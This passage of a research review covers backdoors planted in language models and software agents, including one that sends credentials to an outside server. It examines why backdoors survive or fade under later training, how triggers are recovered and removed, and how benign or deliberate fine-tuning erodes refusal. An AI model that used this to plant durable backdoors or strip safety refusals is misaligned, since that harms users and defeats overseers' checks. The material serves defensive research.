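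Distillation made these backdoors less durable, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found that it made backdoors more durable. They had also linked larger model size to persistence, at least under reinforcement learning, but here the most durable backdoor was in the smaller model. That 8B model had also received the least backdoor training, 37 million tokens against more than 100 million for the others. Across successive checkpoints of the 70B models, however, more backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. The harshest pirate training tried on the 8B model reduced its ASR to about 50% and lowered its score on a mathematics test by more than 20%.

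The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model. Tripling it on the 70B models let pirate training remove the backdoor in less than a tenth of the steps.

The researchers suspect that pirate training works because the new voice spreads to every kind of input, including inputs with the trigger, and displaces the target behaviour. When they trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so pirate training had suppressed it without removing it. In some runs that trained on normal answers, the backdoor also faded and then returned as the same training continued, and the researchers could not predict when this would happen. A single measurement at the end of training can therefore misrepresent how persistent a behaviour is.

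After this replication, *Sleeper Agents* still shows that some backdoors survive some safety training. But it no longer supports a general claim that backdoors survive later training, because changing the optimizer or the source of the normal answers can change the result.

### A backdoor in a software agent

Developers who adapt a backdoored model usually want it to do a job and don't know it has a backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues studied this case in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (October 2026). Their models were software agents that read code, edited files and ran commands. The trigger was a particular comment in the code, and the target behaviour was running a command that sent a file of credentials to an outside server.

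The team planted the backdoor in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, then fine-tuned each one on 5,000 records of successfully completed programming tasks. ASR fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for fixing software problems then left ASR at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 triggered tests, so one percentage point is a single response. In a second set of tests, which placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, the 30B model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, while the two smaller models stayed at 0% and 2%.

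Another 3,100 updates on the original records lowered the 7B model's ASR only from 20% to 17%. The same number of updates on records it had not seen before then lowered it to 2%. Zhan and colleagues warn that these records were not only new but also of failed attempts, so novelty may not be the reason for the drop. The numbers also depend on how the pool of tasks is divided. With an earlier division, the same procedure left the 7B model at 40% and the 3B model at 49%.

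Learning something unrelated but similar in form can also overwrite a backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 115 experiments on tool-using agents, installing a second, known backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time.

Zhan's results don't fit well with the suggestion in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* that a backdoor survives when it falls within the range of the new data. Zhan's backdoor appeared in the middle of programming tasks, and the new data also consisted of programming tasks, yet most of the backdoor disappeared.

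### Estimating the effect of one training step

To explain which backdoors survive, Zhan and colleagues start from what a single step of new training does. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how fast a loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weights a small distance against the gradient. If the gradient of the new training is g and the step size is η, the weights move from θ to θ − ηg, and the loss on the conditional behaviour becomes approximately

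L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η g·G

G is the gradient of L, and g·G is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of g and G. The formula follows from the definition of a slope, since moving each weight a small distance changes L by roughly the slope times the distance, and these changes add up over all the weights. If g·G is positive, the new training lowers L and reinforces the behaviour without anyone intending it, and if g·G is negative, it erodes the behaviour.

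Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has two weights and a 90% probability of producing the target behaviour. L is the negative logarithm of that probability, so L = 0.10. Let G = (2, −1) and η = 0.01. If a new dataset has the gradient g = (−1, 1), then g·G = −3, and one step raises the loss to 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13, which lowers the probability to 88%. If the gradients stayed the same for ten steps, the loss would reach 0.40 and the probability would fall to 67%. A different dataset with g = (1, 1) gives g·G = 1, so one step lowers the loss to 0.09 and slightly strengthens the behaviour. Both datasets change the behaviour even though neither contains the trigger.

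The formula points to two properties of the model at release, which Zhan and colleagues call strength (how low L is at the start) and gradient compatibility (g·G divided by the length of G). To test each property, they made variants of a backdoored model that differed mainly in that property. With compatibility held close to zero, ASR after fine-tuning was 23% for the weakest backdoors and up to 95% for the strongest. All of these variants had learned the backdoor, so measuring whether a behaviour appears is a poor way to judge how well it will survive fine-tuning. Among variants of similar strength, those with higher compatibility generally had a higher final ASR, though not in every case.

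The ordinary backdoors fit this pattern. They mostly faded, and their compatibility was negative at all three model sizes. The 7B model kept the most of its backdoor, and it had both the least negative compatibility and the greatest strength. Three models are too few to tell which property was responsible.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, using models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. They compared backdoors by the cosine similarity between the backdoor's gradient and the clean task's gradient, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. After fine-tuning on clean data, a backdoor with a similarity of 0.20 fell from 100% to 70%, while one with 0.60 stayed at 100%. Taken literally, the estimate implies that the first backdoor should have grown stronger, because 0.20 is positive.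 The mismatch may arise because Cui and colleagues measured the gradients with respect to the model's final internal representations rather than its weights. For the same reason, their similarity scores are useful only relative to one another, and a score of zero does not mark the point between weakening and strengthening.

They then followed the backdoors through several rounds of training, first on clean examples of the task used to plant them, and later on mathematics and programming. They define persistence as the final ASR divided by the initial one. A simple backdoor with a rare-word trigger in Llama-3.2-1B started at 87%, fell to 4% after the first round and ended at 2%, a persistence of 2.3%. The backdoors with closely matching gradients kept 99–100% of their initial ASR. Backdoors written directly into the weights were less reliable at first, with ASRs of 49% to 69%, but still worked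 51% to 55% of the time at the end, which shows that a behaviour can be both unreliable and durable. Cui and colleagues report no gradient similarity for these backdoors, so it is unclear whether the same explanation covers them.

A result on replay, which mixes some clean data from the original task into the later rounds, also bears on refusal. With replay, a backdoor with matching gradients stayed at 100%, even though the replayed data did not contain the trigger. Without replay, it fell to 67%, and accuracy on the original task was also lower. Protecting an ordinary skill can therefore protect a conditional behaviour that has become tied to it.

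The estimate describes one small step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and both gradients change along the way. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can't predict the whole course of training or the effects of reinforcement learning, and that their variants only roughly separate the two properties.

### Narrow basins

*Broadening the Backdoor Basin* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, ICML 2026) attributes the same fading to the shape of the loss. Picture the loss on the backdoor as a landscape, where each position is a setting of the model's weights and the height is the loss at that setting. A working backdoor sits at the bottom of a basin. The researchers shifted the weights of backdoored models by controlled amounts and measured how quickly the loss rose. Conventional poisoning often left the model in a narrow, steep basin, so the modest weight changes from ordinary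 fine-tuning were enough to move it out.

The two explanations correspond to successive terms of one expansion. For any small change Δ in the weights,

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + G·Δ + ½ Δ·HΔ

where H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Zhan's estimate keeps only the slope term, G·Δ. The basin account is about the curvature term that follows it. At the very bottom of a basin, G is zero and the slope term vanishes, so the first-order estimate predicts no change whatever the new data may be. The curvature term then does all the work, and it raises the loss in every direction in which the basin has sides.

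If the slope dominates, the choice of data determines whether a behaviour survives, but if curvature dominates, the distance the weights travel matters more. The strong effect of the learning rate in the Llama replication looks more like the curvature case, though the replicators measured neither slope nor curvature.

*Broadening the Backdoor Basin* covers only small models, with 0.6 to 1.7 billion weights, but its planted behaviours include a fixed refusal, "I cannot help". Cui's main experiments also used a refusal, "sorry, I cannot answer that", as the target behaviour. So later training erases a refusal as easily as any other response when the refusal depends on an arbitrary trigger.

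### What the two accounts imply for refusal

Neither formula requires the trigger to be a fixed string. L can be the loss on refusing harmful requests, with G as its gradient and g as the gradient of the loss on whatever a user trains the model to do. The same mathematics applies exactly, but the terms can have different sizes and signs, so any claim about those for refusal is an inference until someone measures them.

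The slope term is probably negative. Ordinary instruction-following data pairs requests with direct answers, so training that makes direct answers more likely in general should also make them more likely for harmful requests. An arbitrary backdoor trigger, such as an odd string of characters, has much less in common with everyday prompts. On this reasoning, benign fine-tuning is more likely to erode refusal than a backdoor with such a trigger. The closest parallel in backdoor research is pirate training, where a new way of responding spread to inputs that the training data never contained.

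Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, separate the two phenomena for a related reason. They use "safety alignment drift" for changes in refusal that appear across a broad range of inputs without an explicit trigger, including drift towards refusing too much. In their own tests, too, purely benign samples could compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models. Their distinction is useful for sorting attacks, but the same cause could still produce both effects.

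The basin account gives a less definite prediction. *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models tolerate larger random changes to their weights, and that alignment training creates a basin for safety, as it does for mathematics or coding. Benign fine-tuning that stays inside the safety basin should preserve refusal. But the paper also finds that loss still rises steeply in the worst directions. The effect on refusal therefore depends on whether fine-tuning moves the weights in a roughly random direction or in one of these worst directions.

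Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that fine-tuning updates are far from random, so refusal is not as safe as it would be under random updates. If refusal depended on 1,000 directions in a model with 8 billion weights, for example, a random update would place only about one eight-millionth of its squared length in those directions. The paper proves a general version of this result.

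### Measuring refusal after benign fine-tuning

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reports the most direct test. The team started with the released, instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and made others with extra refusal training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned each version on a small set of ordinary examples and on a set 50 times larger, either changing all the weights or training only low-rank adapters. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, averaged over two runs.

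| Model and extra refusal training | Before | All weights, small set | All weights, large set | Adapters, small set | Adapters, large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama, about 10,000 examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, none | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 examples | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
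| Qwen, about 10,000 examples | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

When training could change all the weights, refusal collapsed in every version, far more severely than in Qi's benign tests. The loss can't be compared directly with a fall in ASR, because even a base model doesn't answer every harmful request unsafely. The base Llama-3.1-8B model answered 65.5% of a different set of harmful requests unsafely in tests by Nguyen and colleagues. By that rough standard, an unsafe rate of 75% means hardly any of the effect of refusal training was left.

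Guo and colleagues emphasise that refusal suffered much more than other abilities. This is clearer for Qwen, where training on the small set raised unsafe answers by 56 percentage points but lowered the released version's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by fewer than 5 points. The same training lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%. Because Llama's general abilities were also badly damaged, its lost refusals are not good evidence that refusal is especially fragile.

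Adapters did far less harm than full fine-tuning. The released Qwen model went from 7.3% unsafe answers to only 9.1% after the large set. Llama's rate even fell after the small set, but the protection had weakened considerably by the end of the large one. Benign fine-tuning therefore does not always erase refusal, and a developer's choice between adapters and full fine-tuning can matter more than the amount of data. The smaller harm from adapters fits the basin account, since adapters limit how far the weights can move, but they also limit the directions of movement, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

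The rows with extra refusal training test something like Zhan's idea of strength, and they show that adding more examples does not reliably make refusal durable. Both amounts of extra training reduced unsafe answers to zero before fine-tuning. In Llama, 10,000 examples then helped in three of the four later measurements, but 256 examples left the model worse off than no extra training in all four. In Qwen with adapters and the large set, both versions with extra training ended up less safe than the released model. One possible reason is that a short burst of supervised refusals adds a brittle habit on top of the company's longer training, but Guo and colleagues did not test this. They also do not report the refusal loss, which Zhan's measure of strength requires. The table does show that the refusal rate at release is a poor guide to persistence, since two Llama versions that both started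 with no unsafe answers were 26 points apart after the same fine-tuning.

### Does gradient conflict explain the loss?

Guo and colleagues also tested whether benign data damages refusal because its gradients conflict with safety. They ranked benign examples by two existing proxies for this conflict and fine-tuned Llama on the examples that conflicted least. The examples chosen with the first proxy led to unsafe answers on 53–55% of harmful requests, compared with 63–83% for randomly chosen examples. Those chosen with the second proxy did less damage than random examples in two versions of the model but more in the version with 10,000 extra refusals (70.6% unsafe answers against 63.4%).

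They conclude that conflict affects how severe the damage is, but that damage can occur without it. The first claim agrees with Zhan's estimate. The second is less certain, because even the examples with the least conflict may still have some, and the better of the two proxies does not use G, the gradient of the refusal loss. A direct test would compute g·G for refusal on several datasets before training and compare the values with the refusal rates afterwards.

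Springer and colleagues offer a reason why data with no conflict at all could still do harm. They assume that the released model is already optimal at refusing, which leaves only the curvature term. They take the curvature of the refusal loss to be sharp in a few sensitive directions and nearly flat elsewhere. Fine-tuning may start out at right angles to the sensitive directions. But its own gradient changes as the weights move, so that after a training time t the weights have travelled

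θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t g + ½ t² (∇g) g

where ∇g describes how the new gradient changes from place to place. Even if the first term misses the sensitive directions, the second may point into them. Movement in those directions then grows with t², and because the refusal loss rises with the square of that movement, the damage grows with t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. A developer who checks refusal early in a run could therefore see almost nothing wrong shortly before it fails.

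The proof holds only for the early part of training and only when the curvature steers the weights towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues call the damage inevitable under these conditions, but that does not establish how often the conditions hold. The released Qwen model lost hardly any refusal when trained with adapters, so the conditions may sometimes be weak or absent.

Their experiments, on models of 1.7 and 3 billion weights, support part of the theory. The curvature was concentrated in a few directions. They also computed an overlap score, Δ·FΔ, where F estimates the curvature of the refusal loss and Δ is the change in the weights from fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning, datasets that did more damage generally had higher scores, with one exception. With adapters, there was no clear relationship. The score requires the finished weight change, so developers could use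 it to flag likely damage before releasing a model, but not to predict damage before training. The experiments did not test the t⁴ rate itself.

### Is refusal in a sharp basin?

Guo and colleagues also measured sharpness, and their results do not match a simple version of the basin account, under which a behaviour that a small dataset can undo should look sharp beforehand. Refusal training made the landscape around refusal flatter, by a factor of about 100 through most of the network. Sharpness near the model's output rose again only after benign fine-tuning, by a factor of 11.2 for refusal and 1.2 for a test of science knowledge.

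The measurement may be partly responsible. Guo and colleagues estimate curvature from the gradients of the refusal loss, which shrink when a model already refuses very confidently. A basin with a flat floor and steep walls close by would look flat by this method. The later rise in sharpness could also be a result of failing refusals rather than their cause. The measurement problem matters less for their finding that curvature is more concentrated for refusal than for science knowledge, because that finding compares proportions. The strongest direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusal and 27% for science. This also agrees with Springer's result. A basin can be flat on average and still be sensitive in a few directions, and training methods that flatten it everywhere may mostly flatten directions that don't need it.

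*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews other researchers' explanations for the erosion, which use neither account. They propose that refusal is concentrated in the first few words of a response, that it depends on a small share of the weights, that similarity between the new data and the safety data matters, and that models are "elastic", meaning they tend to return towards what they learned from their much larger pretraining data. The first two would help explain why there are so few sensitive directions. Elasticity is a real alternative, and it fits the version of the analogy in which refusal corresponds to the attempted removal. But it also applies to backdoors added after pretraining, so it predicts that both will fade and can't by itself explain why one outlasts the other.

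Later training on unrelated data tends to weaken refusal, as backdoor research would predict, and for both behaviours the amount varies enormously with the model and the kind of update. "Erase" may be too strong a word in both cases, since Guo and colleagues could restore refusal with very little repair training, much as the backdoor came back after the model stopped talking like a pirate. Two more specific predictions have not yet been tested on refusal. Zhan's results suggest that reinforcement learning on practical tasks would leave whatever refusal survives fine-tuning largely intact, but all of the later training in Guo's experiments was supervised. Cui's results on replay suggest that mixing in the harmless part of a model's original training data would help to preserve its refusals, even with no harmful requests in the mix. Qi and colleagues took the more direct approach of adding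 refusals to the new data, which lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above its initial 5.5%.

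## How much easier is removal when the trigger is known?

The later training described so far mostly left out the trigger, so any damage to the conditional behaviour was a side effect. Someone who knows the trigger can target the behaviour directly with on-trigger training, which teaches the model to respond differently to inputs that contain the trigger.

A small calculation shows why this helps. Suppose that, on a triggered input, a model either shows the target behaviour, with probability p, or responds normally. Let z = log(p / (1 − p)) stand for the strength of the behaviour. One small step of training towards the normal response on that input changes z by about

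Δz ≈ −η p |∇z|²

where η is the step size, ∇z is the gradient of z, and |∇z|² is the sum of the squares of its slopes. A sum of squares is never negative, so a small step can only weaken the behaviour, whereas a step on ordinary data can also strengthen it, as in Zhan and colleagues' estimate.

Defenders can rarely use this advantage against a backdoor, because they usually don't know the trigger and can't build the training examples without it. Much backdoor research has therefore focused on recovering the trigger from the model itself.

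### Reconstructing a trigger in an image model

The classic method comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). They treat a trigger as a shortcut. Making a clean model read every traffic sign as a speed-limit sign takes large changes to the images, but in a backdoored model one small patch is enough. So for each label, they search for the smallest patch that pushes every image to that label. A patch has a pattern Δ and a mask m, whose values between 0 and 1 set how far the pattern covers each pixel of an image x:

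x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The search then minimises

loss(chosen label, given x′) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. Here |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which measures the size of the patch, and λ sets how strongly the search prefers small patches. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ so that each patch redirected more than 99% of the images.

A model that recognises 43 kinds of traffic sign yields 43 patches, and a real trigger should be much smaller than the rest. To decide what counts as much smaller, they compute

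anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. They flag a small patch when its index is above 2. With invented numbers, if the median size is 100 and the MAD is 10, a patch of size 50 has an index of 3.4 and counts as a likely trigger.

All six backdoored models in the tests scored above 3, and all the clean versions scored below 2. The method also wrongly flagged individual labels, including 23 of the 1,283 in one face-recognition model.

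The reconstructed patches worked at least 97.5% of the time, though they did not always look like the planted triggers. In four models backdoored with the *BadNets* method, the patch appeared in the right place and had roughly the right shape. In two models backdoored with the Trojan Attack, it appeared elsewhere in the image and was a sixth to an eleventh of the trigger's size.

Wang and colleagues then trained each model briefly on correctly labelled images with the patch added. They compared this with training on the actual trigger and on clean images alone. The table gives the original trigger's ASR in per cent.

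| Model | Before | Clean images only | Reconstructed trigger | Actual trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9 | 93.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Traffic signs | 97.4 | 95.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 97.2 | 95.1 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 97.0 | 93.3 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| Faces (Trojan Attack, square) | 99.9 | 10.9 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Faces (Trojan Attack, watermark) | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

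In the first four models, removing the backdoor depended almost entirely on knowing the trigger, and a working imitation was nearly as useful as the actual trigger. In the last two, training on clean images alone removed most or all of the backdoor. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Trojan Attack relies on a few specific neurons, which ordinary training easily resets, while *BadNets* poisoning changes every layer. How much knowing the trigger helps a defender therefore depends on how the attacker installed the backdoor.

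In the traffic-sign model, the outlier test stopped working when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels in a 32-by-32 image, or when more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own backdoors, because the patches for the backdoored labels no longer stood out.

### Why language models are harder to search

A defender can test each of an image classifier's labels as the backdoor's possible target, but a language model can produce any text, so the defender usually has no list of target behaviours to test. Searching for the trigger is also harder in text, because words can't be adjusted gradually as pixel values can.

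The Trojan Detection Competition of 2023 made the problem easier by telling contestants which texts the hidden triggers were meant to produce. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target texts. Contestants received the triggers for 20 of the texts and had to recover the triggers for the other 80. They were scored on how well their strings produced the target text and on recall, which measured how closely the strings matched the planted triggers.

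Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that doing well on recall was much harder than doing well on the first score. The best entries had a recall of about 0.16, no better than sentences sampled at random from similar text. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) reports a best recall of about 0.17 for the same contest and a random baseline of 0.14. Three standard search methods scored below that baseline.

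*Neural Cleanse* showed that a defender may not need the exact trigger to remove a backdoor. But some odd string can make a language model produce almost any text, even if it has no backdoor for that text. Training on such a string might leave the planted trigger working. The competition did not test whether this happens, because contestants could not edit the weights.

A later contest went better. Its *Competition Report* (2024) gives scores for one model of −7.1 with the planted trigger, 2.5 with no trigger, and −7.0 with the best recovered string. The top two recovered strings shared a recognisable fragment with the planted trigger, but another string with no obvious resemblance to it scored −5.1.

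Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds of a US intelligence research programme, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Reese and colleagues also conclude that traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for today's large language models, and that completely removing a discovered backdoor without harming the model is still an unsolved problem.

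### Getting the model to reveal its trigger

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft found a way to look for a backdoor's trigger without searching through all possible text. *The Trigger in the Haystack* reports that backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples used to plant the backdoor. When given only the marker that opens a user's turn, such a model often outputs one of these examples, including the trigger.

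Their scanner collects 510 outputs of this kind and looks for recurring strings. It scores each candidate on three signs of a working trigger: little information passes from the trigger's tokens to the rest of the prompt, the output becomes more predictable, and the response departs from what the model would normally write. It then tests whether the ten highest-scoring candidates change the model's behaviour.

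Bullwinkel and colleagues' method detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with a fixed target text and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. One recovered string looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Partial triggers also often worked. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. A backdoor's trigger is therefore less secret than it seems, because the model may both reveal it and respond to approximate versions. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that their method is mainly for fixed triggers and that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to a more exact trigger.

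Broader triggers are closer to the refusal case. Qin, Hua and colleagues, in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B to reply "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a request involved fruit. Knowing only the response, they searched for changes to the activations that would produce it, then looked up which of the model's features those changes resembled. These features indicated that the trigger was fruit. The method also worked on two triggers that each combined two topics, one of them in a blind test.

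The method failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned the false claim that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers found activation changes that produced its warning about bananas, but nothing in those changes pointed to peanuts. They suspect that the first set of backdoors was unusually easy because the replies were fixed.

A defender may also have a copy of the model from before the suspicious fine-tuning. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) compared several ways of finding a backdoor from the difference between that copy and the fine-tuned model. The best method, which compares weights, put a word describing the hidden behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. A related method ranked the trigger first or second in some settings. But it ranked the trigger just as high in control models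 trained on the same prompts with normal answers, so a candidate trigger still needs testing. An attacker could hide a backdoor from any one of the methods, but no single evasion technique worked against all of them.

### Erasing a backdoor without finding its trigger

A defender can also try to disrupt the backdoor indirectly, without finding its trigger. Huang and colleagues tested a two-step version of this in August 2026. The defender installs a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then removes it with on-trigger training, hoping the original backdoor disappears too.

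The researchers used Qwen3-8B as an agent that carries out banking, office and household tasks with software tools. The triggers were a place name, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request, or a formal style. The target behaviours included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. The researchers also trained the model to write a recognition phrase, such as "Language trigger detected!", when a trigger appeared, which let them measure recognition and action separately.

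They ran 115 experiments in which the second backdoor shared neither its trigger nor its action with the first. The second failed to install in 15 of them. In the other 100, the original backdoor was gone in 56, persisted in 15 and partly survived in 10. In the remaining 19 it was rerouted, meaning the model usually still recognised the original trigger but no longer produced the original action. In 8 of these, the original trigger set off the new backdoor's action at least half the time.

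No original backdoor persisted when both triggers were of the same general type, such as two languages. Huang and colleagues attribute this to both triggers using the same link between recognition and action, so that the second backdoor overwrote the first. They gave every trigger of a given type the same recognition phrase, which may have strengthened the effect. A defender who doesn't know the trigger might also choose the wrong type.

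The second step, removing the new backdoor, usually removed what remained of the original too, leaving it with an ASR below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. It worked better when the researchers trained the model to carry on with the user's task (21 of 22) than when they trained it to acknowledge the new trigger and decline the malicious instruction (14 of 18). These rates may overstate how well the method works, since backdoors that had fully survived the first step were underrepresented in the runs.

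Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two, three or four backdoors trained into the same model, and found that the backdoors were harder to remove. They also tested a defender who knows one of the original triggers and trains the model on it directly.

| What the defender does | What happens to the original backdoors |
|---|---|
| Installs a second backdoor in a model with one | 56 of 100 erased |
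| Installs another backdoor in a model with several | 28 of 78 erased |
| Installs and then removes a backdoor in a model with one | 35 of 40 below 5% ASR |
| Installs and then removes a backdoor in a model with several | 19 of 21 below 5% ASR |
| Trains on one known trigger in a model with several | The targeted backdoor is always removed, and 52 of 60 measurements of the others are below 5% |

On-trigger training always removed the backdoor it targeted, while installing an unrelated backdoor failed in almost half the cases. On-trigger training also removed most backdoors it did not target. The exceptions mostly came from training on the internet-address trigger, which had the least effect on other backdoors. In one model, a French-language trigger for transferring money still worked every time after this training.

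The source of the demonstrations, as well as the secrecy of the trigger, helped the surviving backdoors last. The researchers rebuilt the five household-task backdoors that had survived best, using demonstrations from a different model. The new versions worked just as reliably at first, but the same later training erased four of the five. This fits the finding from the *Sleeper Agents* replication that the source of the training examples can change how long a backdoor lasts. All of these experiments used one model and one set of tasks.

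### Recognition can outlast the behaviour

A model can still recognise a trigger after it has stopped acting on it. In three models that Huang and colleagues trained to acknowledge the second trigger and decline, recognition stayed at 100% while the malicious action stopped. This is partly because the training rewarded the model for continuing to write the recognition phrase. The rerouted backdoors are better evidence because nobody trained the model to keep recognising the old trigger in those cases.

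Huang and colleagues also examined one model's intermediate activations with a tool that estimates which words each activation makes more likely. After both steps, the model responded normally to the original trigger, an internet address, but words related to the trigger still appeared among the tool's top ten at some layers. This is weak evidence that the model still recognised the address, because similar words had been prominent when the backdoored model read a harmless address. The words may come from checking for a trigger.

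### The trigger for refusal is public but imprecise

Nobody has to reconstruct the trigger for refusal, because developers publish policies on what their models should decline, and anyone can find examples by prompting the models. The boundary a model has learned isn't public, and it can differ from the policy.

Xue and colleagues use the term "refusal triggers" for harmless cues that training has tied to refusal. In a request for help making a fake testimonial video, for example, the cues include the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". Reese and colleagues use the term "natural" trojans for a similar problem in other models, which arises when a model learns an accidental shortcut, such as associating cows with grass.

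The strength of the association depends on the benign examples in the training mix. Trained without any, an uncensored Llama 3 model refused all the innocent rewrites of its harmful training requests and 96% of the loosest paraphrases. In a Llama 2 model's activations, the harmless requests it refused were also closer to these rewrites than the harmless requests it answered.

General-purpose benign data did little to prevent the worst over-refusal. With about 22,000 such examples in the training data, the Llama 3 model refused 96% of school mathematics problems and 99% of database queries. When Xue and colleagues replaced them with 248 benign examples built from the refusal triggers, the rates fell to 1% and 5%. On a test made up of requests designed to sound alarming, the model still refused 59%, down from nearly 100%. The model also became somewhat less safe. On one test, the share of harmful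 requests it complied with rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, though it had been 86% before refusal training.

This is on-trigger training by a developer, with the harmless cue as the trigger and a helpful answer as the new response. It needed far less data than the general approach because it targeted the cue directly. It also narrowed a broad trigger, weakening refusal of harmless wording while keeping most of the refusal of harmful requests. But the same training run included harmful requests paired with refusals, so the result doesn't show that refusal would survive later training on the harmless cues.

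### Does a broad trigger protect refusal?

A person who wants to remove refusal knows its trigger but can't train on every possible harmful request. Whether this protects refusal depends on how closely the model links its responses to different requests. In the calculation from the start of the section, a training step on request 1 changes the tendency to refuse request 2 by about

Δz₂ ≈ −η p₁ ∇z₁·∇z₂

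where p₁ is the probability of refusing request 1. If refusals of both requests depend on the same weights in the same way, the product ∇z₁·∇z₂ is large and positive, and weakening one weakens the other. If they depend on different weights, the product is close to zero and the second refusal survives.

Some backdoor results suggest that the links are often strong. When Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers that all led to the same traffic-sign label, each search found only one, yet three rounds of search and training reduced all nine to below 5% ASR. The triggers were identical white squares in different positions, so it isn't surprising that removing one affected the others. Huang and colleagues ran a harder test, using several backdoors with different triggers and actions, and training on one still removed most of the rest.

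However, *AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) found that triggers that vary from prompt to prompt are harder to remove than fixed ones, even when the defender knows many of the variants.

Refusal has features of both cases. Its triggers vary widely, but safety refusals across categories share a common core, and a single direction is often enough to switch them off. The variety of triggers therefore can't be relied on to preserve refusal as a whole. Training against refusal in some categories is more likely to remove it unevenly, with refusals surviving in categories that have less in common with those.

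### How much protection does secrecy give?

A backdoor is harder to remove when its trigger is secret, because the most reliable removal method requires the trigger. Refusal can't be secret in the same way, because a model has to refuse harmful requests from anyone. Some researchers have still tried to reinforce refusal with a secret trigger.

Keeping the trigger secret protected some backdoors much more than others. The four *BadNets* models had an attack success rate above 93% after training on clean images and below 2% after training on the actual trigger. This is almost exactly what we would expect if secrecy were the main reason backdoors last. But secrecy gave little protection to the two Trojan Attack models, which lost most or all of their backdoors after training on clean images, or to the software agents that Zhan and colleagues tested, which lost most of theirs after training on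 ordinary programming data.

Secrecy also matters less for refusal when unrelated training is enough to destroy it. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, refusal collapsed whenever benign fine-tuning could change all the weights, so knowing the trigger would have added little. The released Qwen model trained with adapters lost hardly any refusal, which shows that its refusal resists accidental damage but not that it would survive deliberate training on harmful requests. Qi and colleagues had already found in 2023 that such deliberate training weakened refusal far more than benign training did.

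Most backdoor research makes refusal look more durable against deliberate removal than it is, because it measures persistence against a defender who doesn't know the trigger. The smaller set of experiments in which the defender does know it is a better guide. Researchers usually include these experiments only as a best case to compare their own methods against, but someone trying to remove refusal ordinarily knows the trigger. A direct comparison would put a backdoor and a trained refusal of similar initial strength in the same model, then measure how much of each survives the same amount of further training, with and without its trigger in the training data.

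## Can refusal be cut out of the weights as backdoors can?

In fine-tuning, the training process determines which weights change, while an edit directly changes weights chosen beforehand. An edit can remove a behaviour cleanly only if the behaviour depends on a small part of the network that has no other important function. Otherwise, some of the behaviour will survive the edit, the model's utility will fall, or both.

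Backdoor researchers had some reason to expect both conditions to hold. A backdoored network performs almost as well on clean inputs as an ordinary one, so it must have had spare capacity for an extra rule. Refusal training also leaves most of a model's abilities intact, so the same argument might apply to refusal.

### Cutting out idle neurons

Gu and colleagues had observed that triggers activate neurons that stay inactive on clean images. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) based a defence on this in *Fine-Pruning*. They measured how active each neuron in one late layer was on clean inputs. They then pruned (permanently disabled) neurons in that layer, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs had dropped by about 4 percentage points.

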